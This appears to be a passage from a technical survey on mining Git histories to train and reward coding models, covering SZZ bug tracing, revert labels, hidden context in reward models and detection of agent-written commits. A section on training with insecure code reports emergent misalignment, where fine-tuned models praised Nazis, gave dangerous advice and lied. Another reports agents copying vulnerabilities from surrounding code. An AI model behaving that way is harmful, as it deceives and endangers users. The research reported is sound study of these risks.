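The 250-day median is very uncertain because it comes from only about two patches, 0.27 percent of the roughly 730 of that kind. The lower revert rates also don't show that tools lead to better code. Between 22 and 47 percent of the tool-supported patches went into an area for unfinished code that isn't yet part of the running kernel, compared with 1 percent of the handwritten patches. Mistakes there affect fewer people, so maintainers have less reason to revert patches.

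### Tracing a bug to the commit that introduced it

Maintainers often repair a faulty change instead of reverting it. To find the change that caused the bug, researchers commonly use SZZ, an algorithm named after Śliwerski, Zimmermann and Zeller, who proposed it in 2005. Applied to the squashed commit that fixed `average`, it works as follows:

1. Find a commit that fixes a bug. The message "Fix crash on empty list" and the link to issue 41 identify this one.
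2. List the lines that the fix removed or changed. In the function's file, these are `def average(xs):` and `return sum(xs) / len(xs)`.
3. Find the commit that last changed each line before the fix, using Git's blame command. Both lines lead to the commit that created `average`.
4. Discard any commit made after the user reported the bug, since it could not have caused it. Label the remaining commits "bug-inducing".

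SZZ gives the right answer here only because of the rename. Without the rename, the fix would have added the guard's two lines and removed nothing, so SZZ would have had no lines to trace.

SZZ can also trace the second bug, in which the rename broke another program. The commit that restored `xs` removed three lines containing `values`, all of which came from the merged fix for issue 41. SZZ therefore labels that fix as bug-inducing. The label is correct, but it covers the whole commit, including the guard that the maintainer kept. A trainer who keeps the line-level results would at least know that the maintainer did not change the `raise` line.

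### Where tracing fails

For *SZZBench*, Higo, Kondo and colleagues (2026) built 279 small artificial Git histories in which the commits responsible for each bug are known, and ran four SZZ tools on them in nine configurations. No configuration returned a commit for any of the 14 histories in which the fix only adds code. Training labels from these tools would therefore leave out many cases in which a programmer forgot a check, as the original author of `average` did.

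Cosmetic edits cause a different error. If someone had changed `sum(xs)/len(xs)` to `sum(xs) / len(xs)` before the fix, blame would lead to the person who added the spaces. *Evaluating SZZ Implementations Through a Developer-informed Oracle* (Rosa, Pascarella and colleagues, 2021) describes a series of SZZ variants that address such problems. One ignores comments, blank lines and formatting, another skips merges and changes to file permissions, and later ones also exclude refactorings.

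Another remedy is to trace each name and symbol separately, so that reformatting has no effect. In Higo and colleagues' tests, this solved 31 histories that the line-based version of the same algorithm had failed, but failed 23 that the line-based version had solved. In one failure, the fix changed `return locked` to `return !locked`. The line-based version can trace the old line, but the symbol-based version has nothing to trace because the fix only adds an exclamation mark.

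A bug can also appear without any mistake in the project's own code. For example, a library may change its behaviour in a new release, forcing a maintainer to edit a call that had worked for years. SZZ then identifies the last commit that edited the call as the source of the bug, even though the call was correct at the time. Rosa and colleagues mention earlier work by Rodríguez-Pérez and others that separates bugs caused by external dependencies from those caused by changes to the source code, the only kind SZZ can detect.

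The first step, finding bug fixes, also introduces errors. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (Khosravani and Mockus, 2026) identified fixes by keywords in commit messages and checked the method on 288 commits. About 9 percent of the commits it marked as fixes were something else, and it missed 18 percent of the real fixes. Relying on bug reports doesn't fully solve this, because people also use bug trackers to request improvements. Of the 4,111 reports behind the handwritten Linux patches, 47 were marked as enhancements, and others may have been unmarked requests for new behaviour.

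Issue 41 could have been such a request. If the documentation had told callers to check for empty lists, the original function would have worked as intended, and the user would have been asking for a new feature. SZZ would still have labeled the commit that created `average` as bug-inducing.

### Measuring the accuracy of SZZ

To measure SZZ's accuracy on real projects, researchers need to know which commit caused each bug. Rosa and colleagues used fixes whose developers had named that commit in the message, such as one from the Apache Thrift project that ends "fix bug in comparator introduced by e58f75d". They searched 19.6 million commits for such messages with automatic language analysis, then checked the 3,585 candidates by hand and kept 1,930. When they tested nine SZZ variants on these fixes, there were some for which no variant found the commit that caused the bug.

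A developer's statement of which commit caused a bug is better evidence than researchers' guesses about unfamiliar code, but the sample may favour SZZ. Developers are more likely to name the commit if it was easy to find, and they may have found it with the same blame command that SZZ uses.

Artificial histories can show how settings change SZZ's errors, but not how accurate SZZ is in practice. In the table, precision is the share of flagged commits that caused the bug, and recall is the share of commits that caused the bug that the tool flagged.

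| Method | Histories solved, of 279 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyDriller, a widely available tool | 161 | 78% | 69% |
| Tracing individual symbols | 164 | 84% | 64% |
| SZZ Unleashed, default setting | 28 | 52% | 77% |
| Always naming the second commit | 160 | – | – |

By default, SZZ Unleashed follows each line two steps further back than the basic algorithm. It finds more of the commits that introduced bugs but also flags more that did not, and an answer with any extra commit usually counts as a failure. Always choosing the second commit solves almost as many histories as PyDriller without using the code, although both methods solve only 97 of the same histories. The number of solved histories is therefore a poor measure of how well a tool traces bugs.

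For negative training labels, precision matters more than recall. A trainer can work with fewer examples, but each good commit mislabeled as bad teaches the model to avoid good code. This holds only if the trainer doesn't assume that every commit SZZ didn't flag is good.

Some newer versions of SZZ use language models or agents, which can search beyond the lines that blame returns. For the guard in `average`, such a model could detect that the old function never handled empty lists and look for the commit that created that function. Higo and colleagues cite recent work with agents reporting that many bug-inducing commits lie outside the results of blame. They also cite Serifoğlu and Tüzün, who built a repository of unusual bugs and found that two language models, like SZZ, did worse on these than on ordinary bugs.

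### Reverts and fixes of agent-written code

Khosravani and Mockus compared commits by three coding agents with human commits in the same projects. For each human bug fix, they also looked at the previous commit to the same file, a rough version of SZZ. The last column shows the agents' share of these earlier commits divided by their share of all commits in the project.

| Agent | Agent commits reverted | Human commits reverted | Agent commits before human fixes, relative to chance |
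|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 1.1% | 1.6% | 0.33 |
| Aider | 0.17% | 0.90% | 0.56 |
| OpenHands | 1.38% | 1.03% | 0.38 |

Two of the three agents had fewer commits reverted than people did, and commits from all three preceded human bug fixes less often than chance would predict. In a sample of 357 cases, the rough method agreed with line-by-line SZZ 99 percent of the time on whether an agent or a person had made the earlier change.

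Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) found the opposite pattern in merged pull requests in *Who Finishes the Job?* They report that 3.7 percent of agents' merges needed a fix within 30 days, compared with 2.3 percent of human merges from the same period. Within the same repositories, the odds of needing a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents' merges (95 percent confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39).

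Part of the disagreement may come from who writes the fixes. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that the agent responsible for a merge also opened 70 percent of the pull requests that fixed it. Khosravani and Mockus counted only fixes by humans, so they probably missed many corrections to agents' code. The two studies also cover different agents and ways of working. Most of the pull requests came from Codex, Devin and Copilot, while Claude Code and Aider mainly commit directly from a developer's machine. Both datasets mostly cover agents from 2025, and newer agents may make fewer mistakes.

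*Will It Survive?* (2026) offers another way to reconcile the results. As Takerngsaksiri and colleagues summarise it, developers modify agent-written code less often than human-written code, but a larger share of the changes to agent-written code fix bugs.

The pull request study also shows that a simple rule for finding fixes can produce many false positives. For each of 4,505 agent merges, the researchers first looked for a later pull request that was classified as a fix, was merged within 30 days, and edited at least one of the same files, excluding routine files such as changelogs. They found such a candidate for 22.9 percent of the merges. Human readers and the language model Claude Opus 4.8 then checked whether each candidate corrected a problem that the earlier merge had introduced. They confirmed a fix for only 4.5 percent of all 4,505 merges. Relying on the simple rule would therefore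 have wrongly marked about four in five of the flagged merges as faulty.

### Changes that nobody has reverted yet

A change with no recorded revert may be good, or its fault may not have been found yet. Suppose a project merges 1,000 changes on the first day of each month, and maintainers eventually revert 30 of each batch: 15 within 30 days, 6 more by day 60, 5 more by day 90, and the last 4 by day 180. A trainer collects the data on 1 July and includes only changes that are at least 30 days old. The table shows four of the batches.

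| Merged on | Age on 1 July | Reverts on record | Reverts still to come |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January | 181 days | 30 | 0 |
| 1 April | 91 days | 26 | 4 |
| 1 May | 61 days | 21 | 9 |
| 1 June | 30 days | 15 | 15 |

All four batches pass the 30-day rule and are equally good, but the June batch appears to have half the revert rate of the January batch. If agents wrote most of the June changes and people wrote most of the January ones, the agents would seem twice as reliable. A reward model could likewise wrongly learn to favor anything that distinguishes newer code, such as the use of a recent library.

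The trainer can remove this bias by counting only reverts made within 30 days of each change, which gives every batch 15 reverts. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues used this kind of window and left out merges they could not follow for the full 30 days. This removed 67 of the 130 merges by Claude Code, because so many came near the end of the data.

A short window also catches mainly the faults that appear quickly. A broken build may be noticed within an hour, but the rename in `average` took two months to cause trouble, so it would count as a good change. A model trained on such labels would learn more about keeping the build working than about keeping other people's programs working. The 60-day median for handwritten Linux patches suggests that a 30-day window would miss more than half of their reverts. Yan and colleagues waited at least three months before labelling a commit, though they cite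 a revert that took 811 days.

Survival analysis, which medical researchers use when some patients leave a study early, makes better use of the data. For each period, the trainer divides the number of reverts by the number of unreverted changes still under observation. The June batch counts towards the first 30 days and then drops out, while the older batches supply the later periods. In the example, the share of changes that survive all four periods is

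(1 − 15/1000) × (1 − 6/985) × (1 − 5/979) × (1 − 4/974) = 0.97

which recovers the true revert rate of 3 percent. The method assumes that the later batches will go on to behave like the earlier ones.

The trainer can then estimate the risk that remains for each unreverted change. If p is the share of changes that maintainers eventually revert, and F is the share of those reverts that happen by the change's present age, the chance of a later revert is

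p × (1 − F) / (1 − p × F)

For the June batch, this is 0.03 × 0.5 / 0.985, or 1.5 percent. After a month without a revert, the chance that the change will last has risen only from 97 to 98.5 percent. Because reverts are rare, their absence is weak evidence, and it is weaker still for code that hardly anyone uses.

### Using the labels in training

SZZ supplies the standard labels for training models that predict which commits will cause bugs. Researchers have trained similar models on reverts. *Adapting Bug Prediction Models to Predict Reverted Commits at Wayfair* (2020) describes one at an online retailer, intended to help developers find urgent production bugs sooner. These models warn developers about risky commits rather than write code.

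Yan and colleagues trained a model that flagged 22.2 percent of the commits that developers later reverted and 2.1 percent of the others. Because only 2.53 percent of commits were reverted, only about one in five flagged commits would be one that was later reverted. The most informative features described the developer, such as the number of earlier commits, rather than the change itself. A reward model trained on reverts could therefore learn the habits of inexperienced contributors instead of what was wrong with their code, much as one trained on merge decisions could learn which contributors the maintainers trust.

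The Themis team used reverts only to exclude commits from its training data. A trainer could instead turn a reverted commit into a preference pair in which the old code is better. At the rates Yan and colleagues found, about 76,000 of 3 million merged commits would be reverted, and searching commit messages would identify about 24,000 of them. Many would still need to be removed because maintainers reverted them for reasons unrelated to the code.

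Bug fixes need a different kind of preference pair from reverts. A maintainer who reverts a commit chooses the old code over the new, but one who fixes a bug keeps the change and improves it. SZZ traces the crash in `average` to the commit that created the function. Labelling that commit as worse than the code before it would wrongly train the model to prefer the project without the function.

The trainer should instead mark the fixed version as better than the faulty one. The trainer can make this pair from the fix alone, but the request would then be to repair a crash. The trainer can use SZZ to find the request that led to the faulty code, which here was to write a function that computes an average. With that request, the pair teaches the model to handle empty lists the first time it writes such a function.

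## Learning the habits of one repository

Checking for an empty list before dividing is sensible in almost any project. Raising an exception when the list is empty is a convention that suits this project but not every other. A sales dashboard, for instance, might reasonably show an average of zero on a day without orders. A model trained on the history of `average` may learn both the check and the convention. It may also learn unintended habits from how the trainer prepared the data. If the trainer shows it only the files that each commit changed, for example, it may learn to edit every file it receives.

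Ideally, the model would apply good practice everywhere, follow a convention only in projects that share it, and learn nothing from the accidents. These are hard to tell apart in a single commit, but comparing projects helps. A habit that is consistent within each project but varies between projects is probably a convention. One that recurs across unrelated projects is more likely to be good practice, though bad habits can be widespread too.

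### Why conventions are worth learning

Reviewers often comment on conventions. In *Learning Natural Coding Conventions*, Allamanis, Barr and colleagues (2014) read 169 code reviews at Microsoft and found comments about conventions in 38 percent of them, including names in 24 percent and formatting in 9 percent. They also read 1,000 commit messages from eight open-source projects, and only 4 percent mentioned a change related to conventions. Developers seem to settle most questions of convention before the code reaches the main history. Finished commits therefore show what a project's conventions are, but review comments are better evidence of which ones people care about.

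A formatting program can enforce a project's written conventions, but a newcomer has to infer the unwritten ones from the code. Allamanis and colleagues built a tool called Naturalize that infers such conventions for names and formatting. It uses a simple language model, trained on the project's files, that predicts each token from the four before it. To check a name, the tool collects other names that appear in similar surroundings, substitutes each one, and ranks the results by their probability under the model.

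A tool that ranks names by probability could replace every unusual name with a common one, even where the code does something unusual. To prevent this, the researchers replaced all rare names in the training data with a single placeholder. Where the placeholder ranks highest, a rare name is normal, so the tool leaves the existing name alone.

The researchers tested Naturalize on ten Java projects by checking whether it could recover the developers' chosen names using only each project's other files. When it made suggestions for half of the names, its top suggestions were right 94 percent of the time. Adding code from other projects improved accuracy by about 3 percent for variables and 10 percent for method calls, so some naming habits are common to many projects. The researchers also sent 18 patches based on the tool's suggestions to five popular projects, which accepted 14 of them according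 to the paper's abstract and 12 according to its evaluation section.

This test measures consistency rather than quality, so Naturalize would recommend a bad name if the project always used it. Consistency is still useful, though. If the project's other functions called their lists `xs`, Naturalize might have advised against renaming the variable in `average`, and the other program would not have broken.

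### Writing lessons from past commits

Naturalize learns from a project's current files. *Learning to Commit*, by Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), tries to learn from its past changes as well. They argue that maintainers often reject working code from agents because it ignores local conventions or rewrites functions that the project already has. Their method has an agent practise on old commits:

1. The agent receives the project as it was before a commit, with a description of the task, and writes its own patch without seeing the real one.
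2. It then receives the real change and compares the two, looking at which files they edit, how they solve the problem, which of the project's own functions they use, and their style.
3. It updates a document of lessons, adding new ones, correcting some and removing any that the real change contradicts.

The agent receives the whole document for each new task. The method doesn't retrain the underlying model, so a developer can read the lessons and delete a wrong one.

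When the agent practises on the fix to `average`, it might return zero for an empty list, while the real commit raises an exception. The agent might then record the lesson "Raise an exception when a function receives invalid input." That lesson is broader than the evidence, which concerns one function and one kind of input. The difference between the patches could also be arbitrary, like the choice between `not xs` and `len(xs) == 0`, because no maintainer saw the agent's attempt and rejected it. Later commits can correct such a lesson only if they involve the same question.

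Li and colleagues tested the method on an internal reinforcement learning repository in which experts had reviewed every commit. They filtered 2,738 commits down to 386 substantial ones, then chose 24 for learning and seven later ones as test tasks. A language model wrote the task descriptions from the commit messages and diffs, leaving out solution details. Claude Opus 4.6 did the tasks with and without the lessons.

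They built the lessons in four ways, by combining two choices. The agent either studied the commits one after another, updating a single document, or studied them separately and merged the lessons at the end. For each test task, it used lessons from either all 24 commits or only those in the same category, such as concurrency. In the table, file overlap is the number of files that both the agent and the real commit changed, divided by the number that either changed. Extra length is how much longer the agent's patch was than the real one. The last column shows how often Claude and Gemini, acting as judges, preferred the patch written with lessons; some comparisons were ties.

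| How the agent learned | File overlap, with and without lessons | Extra length, with and without lessons | Wins with lessons (Claude, Gemini) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One after another, all commits | 80%, 61% | 69%, 159% | 55%, 58% |
| Separately, same category | 80%, 68% | 62%, 88% | 54%, 57% |
| Separately, all commits | 81%, 72% | 80%, 106% | 46%, 54% |
| One after another, same category | 71%, 71% | 122%, 113% | 26%, 46% |

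The lessons helped in three of the four settings, mainly by making patches shorter and directing the agent to the right files. Without lessons, the agent faced the same seven tasks in every setting, but its file overlap still varied by chance from 61 to 72 percent. The lessons raised the average overlap across the settings from 68 to 78 percent, a gain about as large as that variation.

One task, a bug in how parts of the program shared a random number generator, also had a large influence on the average. The agent with lessons edited exactly the right file, while the agent without them edited an unrelated one. With only seven tasks, a 100-point difference on one moves the average by about 14 points.

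Li and colleagues break down the judges' verdicts for lessons that the agent had learned separately from commits in the same category:

| Question | With lessons better | Without lessons better | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did it edit the right places? | 25% | 41% | 34% |
| Is its logic closer to the real change? | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| Does it avoid unnecessary code? | 54% | 41% | 5% |
| Does it follow the project's style? | 27% | 38% | 36% |

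Across the four questions, the lessons won an average of 39 percent of comparisons and lost 36 percent. They did worse on style, the most obvious thing for a project's history to teach. An agent can see the project's style in the files it reads, so written lessons about style may add little. History is more likely to help with things that are hard to find in the current files, such as where a certain kind of fix belongs.

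The experiment covers one repository, 24 learning commits and seven test tasks, and Li and colleagues report no results from running the project's tests on the patches. They also did not compare the method with simpler ones, such as giving the agent the same 24 commits to read or a maintainer's style guide, so it is unclear how much the practice attempts contribute.

### When projects disagree

Most reward models learn from many projects at once. Suppose a trainer has 900 examples from a project that raises an exception for empty lists and 100 from a project that returns zero, and the model's input doesn't show which project each example comes from. A model that imitates these examples will raise an exception 90 percent of the time in both projects. A reward model trained on them will always score the exception higher, and a code-writing model trained to maximise that score will tend never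 to return zero, even in the smaller project.

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects people's judgements but is not part of the model's input. In repository data, this includes the project, the maintainer and the date. They prove that a reward model trained on comparisons using the Bradley-Terry formula ranks options by their Borda count, which is the average probability that an option wins a comparison with another option. The proof assumes unlimited data in which every pair of options appears equally often.

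This ranking can go wrong. Suppose a project can keep `xs` as the name of a function's parameter, rename it to `values`, or accept both names. In an application, where no outside program calls the function, the new name makes the code slightly easier to read, and supporting both names is clutter. In a library, the rename breaks other people's programs.

| Option | Value to an application | Value to a library |
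|---|---|---|
| Keep `xs` | 0 | 0 |
| Rename to `values` | 1 | −10 |
| Accept both names | −1 | −1 |

Assume that each project always chooses the option with the higher value. If 60 percent of the comparisons come from applications, the rename beats each alternative 60 percent of the time, so its Borda count is 0.6. Keeping `xs` beats the rename 40 percent of the time and always beats accepting both names, so its count is (0.4 + 1) / 2, or 0.7. The table repeats the calculation for other mixtures:

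| Comparisons from applications | Borda count of renaming | Borda count of keeping `xs` | Average value of renaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.70 | −3.4 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | −1.2 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.53 | 0.45 |

When 60 percent of the comparisons come from applications, the reward model scores keeping `xs` above the rename, even though most projects would choose the rename. The third option, which no project wants, causes this. At 80 percent, the model scores the rename higher, even though the rename does more good than harm on average only above about 91 percent. This happens because each comparison records which option won, but not by how much.

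Some comparisons appear in repositories more often than others. Few programmers would write a version that accepts both names, and if nobody did, the reward model would give the majority's choice the higher score. The ranking therefore depends partly on which alternatives people happened to write.

Collecting more data of the same kind will not fix this. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average value of each option from comparisons alone when the context is hidden. They also show that the ranking usually comes out right if the hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every option, as careless mistakes might.

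The researchers tested the effect on chatbot data in which some people had chosen the more helpful of two answers and others the less harmful one. They gave reward models pairs of answers to prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving dangerous help. A model trained only on the harmlessness judgements preferred the dangerous answer in 3.7 percent of pairs, and one trained only on the helpfulness judgements preferred it in 52.4 percent. A model trained on both, without labels to distinguish them, preferred it in 25.1 percent.

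Their remedy is to have the reward model predict a range of scores for each answer instead of a single number. A wide range suggests that the answer's value depends on something the model can't see. When they ranked answers by the low end of the range instead of the average, the share of dangerous answers that the model preferred fell from 32.1 to 13.4 percent in one version of the method, and accuracy on helpfulness did not change. In the example with `xs`, the rename would have a wide range, and its low end would reflect the harm to libraries. But the experiment used conversations, and the results may be less clear for code.

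### Telling the model which project it is in

The most direct remedy is to include the hidden context in the model's input, such as the project's surrounding code, its written rules or a document of lessons. The model can then learn to rename variables in applications and leave them alone in libraries. The project's name would be less useful, because the model would learn nothing from the name of a project it had never seen. The trainer also needs enough examples from different projects for the model to learn which clues matter.

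Limiting how much data each project supplies, as Zhu and colleagues did for Clean-PR, prevents a few large projects from dominating. But if the project that raises exceptions and the one that returns zero supplied equal numbers of examples, the reward model would score the two versions equally. It would no longer favor the wrong version for the smaller project, but it couldn't identify the right version for either. Limits also don't prevent the most common kind of project from dominating. If 80 percent of the projects are applications, the model will still prefer the rename.

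Naming the criterion, as Themis does, can help people agree on some comparisons. Maintainers of applications and libraries could all accept that `values` is more readable and that the rename is worse for compatibility. They would still weigh the two differently, so somebody has to supply the weights for each project. Themis has no criterion for compatibility, so its labels could record only the benefit of this rename. Naming a criterion also doesn't help when projects disagree about what satisfies it, such as which style of name is more readable.

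Showing the model its surroundings is the only one of these remedies that can produce the right answer in both kinds of project. The other two are still useful alongside it, because a model with too few clues about a project falls back on what it learned from other projects.

### Accidents of the data

An early version of the model in *SWE-RL* (Wei, Duchenne and colleagues, 2025) edited every file in its input. Its training data included only the files that each pull request changed, so it never saw the thousands of other files that maintainers had decided to leave alone.

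The researchers fixed this by asking a language model to list files that were relevant to each pull request but unchanged, then adding those files to the input, so the model now had to work out where the fault was. The same kind of problem can occur whenever a trainer uses the answer to select the input. A model given only functions that somebody later fixed, for example, may learn that every function contains a bug.

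More data would not have corrected the model, because every new example would have followed the same pattern. Testing on held-out examples prepared the same way would not have revealed the problem either. A trainer has to test the model under the conditions in which people will use it, with irrelevant files in the input and some code that needs no change.

### Conventions change

A project's history also mixes its present conventions with ones it has abandoned. Suppose a ten-year-old project switched from returning zero to raising exceptions a year ago, and its developers have always worked at the same pace. About 90 percent of the examples follow the old convention. If the trainer halves the weight of an example for every year of its age, the new convention's share rises from 10 to 50 percent. Halving the weight every six months raises it to 75 percent. However, this weighting also discounts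 old examples of good practice that are as valid as ever.

The best evidence on how quickly old data lose their value comes from models that predict which changes will cause bugs. In *Are Fix-Inducing Changes a Moving Target?*, McIntosh and Kamei (2018) studied 37,524 changes to Qt, a toolkit for building applications, and OpenStack, a system for running cloud services. Their models predicted bugs from features such as the size of a change and its author's experience. A year after training, the models were considerably less accurate, and the importance of each feature had fluctuated. McIntosh and Kamei recommend retraining with data from the last three months.

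Later work suggests that this decline is not universal. In *Does chronology matter in JIT defect prediction?*, Jahanshahi, Jothimani and colleagues (2021) got the same results as McIntosh and Kamei on the original data. On four other projects, including Mozilla and the database PostgreSQL, they found no loss of accuracy over time, although the importance of the features still shifted. They also used a different kind of prediction model, which may also explain part of the difference.

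Faulty labels may explain part of the decline. In *Watch out for Extrinsic Bugs!*, Rodríguez-Pérez, Nagappan and Robles (2020) read the 1,880 OpenStack bug reports behind the original study. They judged that 29.1 percent did not describe bugs and that another 11.3 percent described bugs with causes outside the project's history. After they removed the bugs with outside causes, the models lost less accuracy within a year, though they still lost some.

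All of this concerns bugs rather than preferences, and conventions may change faster or slower. A trainer can measure the change directly by training on a project's older decisions and testing on progressively newer ones. The Themis reward models would be good ones to test first, since they learned only from old commits.

### Flaws that a project has accepted

Accepted code can contain mistakes that no maintainer noticed. *Cracks in The Stack* (2025) used version histories to look for outdated files in The Stack v2, a large public collection of code for training language models. In a smaller, more carefully cleaned version of the collection, about 9 million files (10.18 percent) had a newer version. Judging by the words in their commit messages, 14.36 percent of these newer versions (about 1.3 million files) fixed bugs. Thousands of files contained publicly known security vulnerabilities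 that their projects had since repaired. A trainer can use the history to replace these old files with the repaired ones.

Unfixed flaws are harder to deal with, and an agent that follows a project's habits may copy them. Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, using five widely used C and C++ projects. They removed 20 pieces of code in which memory-safety bugs had once occurred and asked agents to write them again. Each task had two versions, one where similar code elsewhere in the project included the necessary safety check and one where it did not. The agent succeeded if the project compiled and an input known to trigger the original bug no longer did so.

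All five agents' success rates fell when the similar code was insecure, by 25 to 49 percentage points and by 35.4 on average. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate, for example, fell from 91 to 42 percent. The researchers had chosen tasks for which closely similar code existed, so the effect in everyday work is probably smaller. In another experiment, agents wrote new web applications next to existing ones that they didn't need to read, and the average gap between secure and insecure surroundings was only 7.8 points.

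Instructions changed the size of the effect in the C and C++ projects:

| Instruction to the agent | Gap between secure and insecure surroundings |
|---|---|
| None | 25 to 49 points |
| Follow the project's structure and style | 39 to 55 points |
| Avoid copying bugs, or follow good security practice | 11 to 32 points |

Asking an agent to respect a project's conventions thus made it copy more of the project's flaws. Warning it against copying bugs reduced the harm from insecure code nearby, but in the web applications it also reduced the benefit of secure code. The agents seem to have relied less on all existing code, without getting better at telling good habits from bad.

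When the researchers asked three of the agents to review the vulnerable code they had just written, the agents identified the bug in 69.9 percent of cases. When asked to explain the code instead, they said in 76.5 percent of cases that they had followed similar code elsewhere. An agent's explanation of its own behaviour may be wrong, but the comparison between secure and insecure surrounding code supports this one. A separate security review after the agent finishes would therefore catch many of these flaws while still letting the agent follow the project's conventions as it writes.

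The agents in these experiments read the insecure code while working but were not trained on it. Training on such code could build the same flaws into a model, which would then repeat them in other projects.

### Training on insecure code

Some experiments suggest that training a model on insecure code can also harm its behavior outside programming. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, on examples in which an assistant answers programming requests with insecure code. The users had not asked for insecure code, and the assistant did not warn them about it (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, *Conditional misalignment*, 2026). When asked questions unrelated to programming, the trained models praised Nazis, gave dangerous medical advice and lied. Betley and colleagues called this "emergent misalignment".

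The effect seems to depend on what the examples imply about the assistant. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues did not find the effect after training on secure code, or on insecure code that the user had requested for educational purposes. Dubiński and colleagues later found it in GPT-4.1 after training on the educational examples, but only when the test questions contained cues from the training prompts.

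Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced the effect in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only two of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. It usually appeared late in training, after the model had mostly learned to write insecure code. In five of the seven training runs that showed the effect, the researchers could have avoided it by stopping early, with at least 90 percent of the coding task already learned. They also note that the original team's best-known result, a misalignment rate of about 20 percent, came from eight questions selected for their interesting answers. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6 percent.

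The form of the training data also affects how a fine-tuned model behaves. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found that a fine-tuned model behaved worse on questions that the original model represented as similar to the training data. They also rewrote harmful medical advice as code and insecure code as advice, keeping the content the same. Across the models and datasets they tested, the code versions produced about half as much misalignment as the advice versions.

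Ordinary commits differ from these examples because most are not insecure, and the insecure ones are usually honest mistakes, often fixed later in the same history. Commits also don't show an assistant giving a trusting user something harmful. Training a model to predict commits should therefore be much less likely to teach it to deceive or harm people.

Diluting the insecure code with harmless data does not fully prevent misalignment. When Dubiński and colleagues mixed the insecure examples with ordinary helpful conversations, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4 percent of the standard questions, even when 90 percent of the mixture was insecure code. But when they told the model to format its answers as a Python string, which resembled the training data, the rate was 22.3 percent with only 20 percent insecure code in the mixture. Some misalignment remained even when insecure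 code made up 5 percent of the mixture.

Coding agents work almost entirely in contexts that look like code, so a test with ordinary questions could miss such a problem. None of these experiments trained a model on real commits with their natural share of accidental vulnerabilities. Until one does, the more likely danger for models trained on repositories is the one Sun and colleagues measured, where an agent writes insecure code because the project already contains some.

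## Machine-written commits and the human edits made to them

A project's history is evidence of what developers want only if developers made the choices in it. Coding agents now write many of the commits and pull requests on GitHub, and AI tools write some of the review comments. If an agent had written the guard in `average`, the commit would show what a language model tends to write, and only a person's decision to merge it, or their edits before merging, would show what that person wanted.

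### How much of the record is still human

Much of the research on agents' pull requests relies on the AIDev dataset. *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025) introduced it with 456,535 pull requests from 61,453 repositories. *AIDev* (2026), by Li, Zhang and Hassan, describes a later version, which has 932,791 pull requests from 116,211 repositories and runs to 1 August 2025. OpenAI's Codex opened 87 percent of the pull requests in this version, so totals for the full dataset mostly reflect one agent's activity.

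Most studies use a smaller, curated part of AIDev that includes comments, reviews and diffs. It originally contained 33,596 pull requests from repositories with more than 100 stars. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Reliable Mining of Heterogeneous AI Coding-Agent Data*, downloaded a newer version in August 2026. That version had 71,677 pull requests from six agents, the most recent from October 2025.

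Estimates of how common AI-written code is usually count projects. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) estimates that 15 to 19 percent of GitHub projects showed traces of coding agents in October 2025. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite an estimate of 22 to 29 percent for February 2026. A project counts if it has a single trace, so these figures are a poor guide to the share of commits.

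In an archive of more than 180 million Git repositories, Khosravani and Mockus found 315,426 projects with at least one commit attributed to AI between December 2025 and April 2026. In those projects, AI's share of commits, excluding those by simple bots, rose from 1.6 percent in December to 6.7 percent in March. The detected share across all public projects must be lower, because the remaining projects had no detected AI commits. The true share is higher than the detected share by an unknown amount.

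### Signs of AI authorship and what they miss

Researchers identify agents' work by the traces it leaves. In *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, Farrag (2026) used accounts, branch names and descriptions to sort pull requests created up to October 2026. Khosravani and Mockus also searched commit messages and configuration files.

| Sign | Example | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Bot account | Copilot, Devin and Google Jules use their own accounts | Agents that work through a developer's account, such as Codex and Claude Code |
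| Co-author line in a commit message | "Co-authored-by: Claude" | Commits where the developer suppressed the line |
| Branch name | A name that starts with `codex/` | Commits made directly to the main branch |
| Text in a description | A link to the Codex task | Commits in a Git copy, which lacks pull request descriptions |
| Configuration file | `CLAUDE.md`, a file of instructions for Claude Code | Which commits the agent wrote |

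Relying on a single sign to detect machine-written commits can miss almost all of them. Khosravani and Mockus found 850,157 Claude Code commits up to late 2025 by checking both bot accounts and commit messages. The bot account alone identified 28,154 of them, or 3.3 percent. A trainer who filtered out only that account would therefore have kept 97 percent of the detected commits.

Commits and pull requests also give opposite pictures of which agents are common. AIDev has 814,522 pull requests from Codex and 5,137 from Claude Code, but Khosravani and Mockus found only 843 commits from Codex. They attribute the difference to how developers use the two agents. Claude Code mostly commits directly, while Codex's work usually arrives in pull requests, and squashing these erases the agent's name from the commit record.

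Some AI use leaves no mark. A programmer who accepts suggestions in an editor commits the result under their own name, and Zi and colleagues note that Cursor's agent visibly signs its work in only a few of the ways people can use it. Samples labelled "human" can therefore contain machine-written code. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) removed 1,044 pull requests by bots and AI agents from AIDev's human sample and compared the remaining 5,574 with agents' work.

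The marks can also create a false preference. Yu and colleagues found that maintainers merged 55.6 percent of agents' pull requests with a co-author line and 77.5 percent of those without one. Codex explains the gap, because it supplied half the pull requests, rarely added the line and had 83 percent of its pull requests merged. Among the other agents' pull requests, those with the line had a merge rate 23.7 percentage points higher than those without it. A reward model trained with access to commit messages might learn to penalize or favor the line, depending on the mix of agents in its training data.

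### How often a person reviews the code

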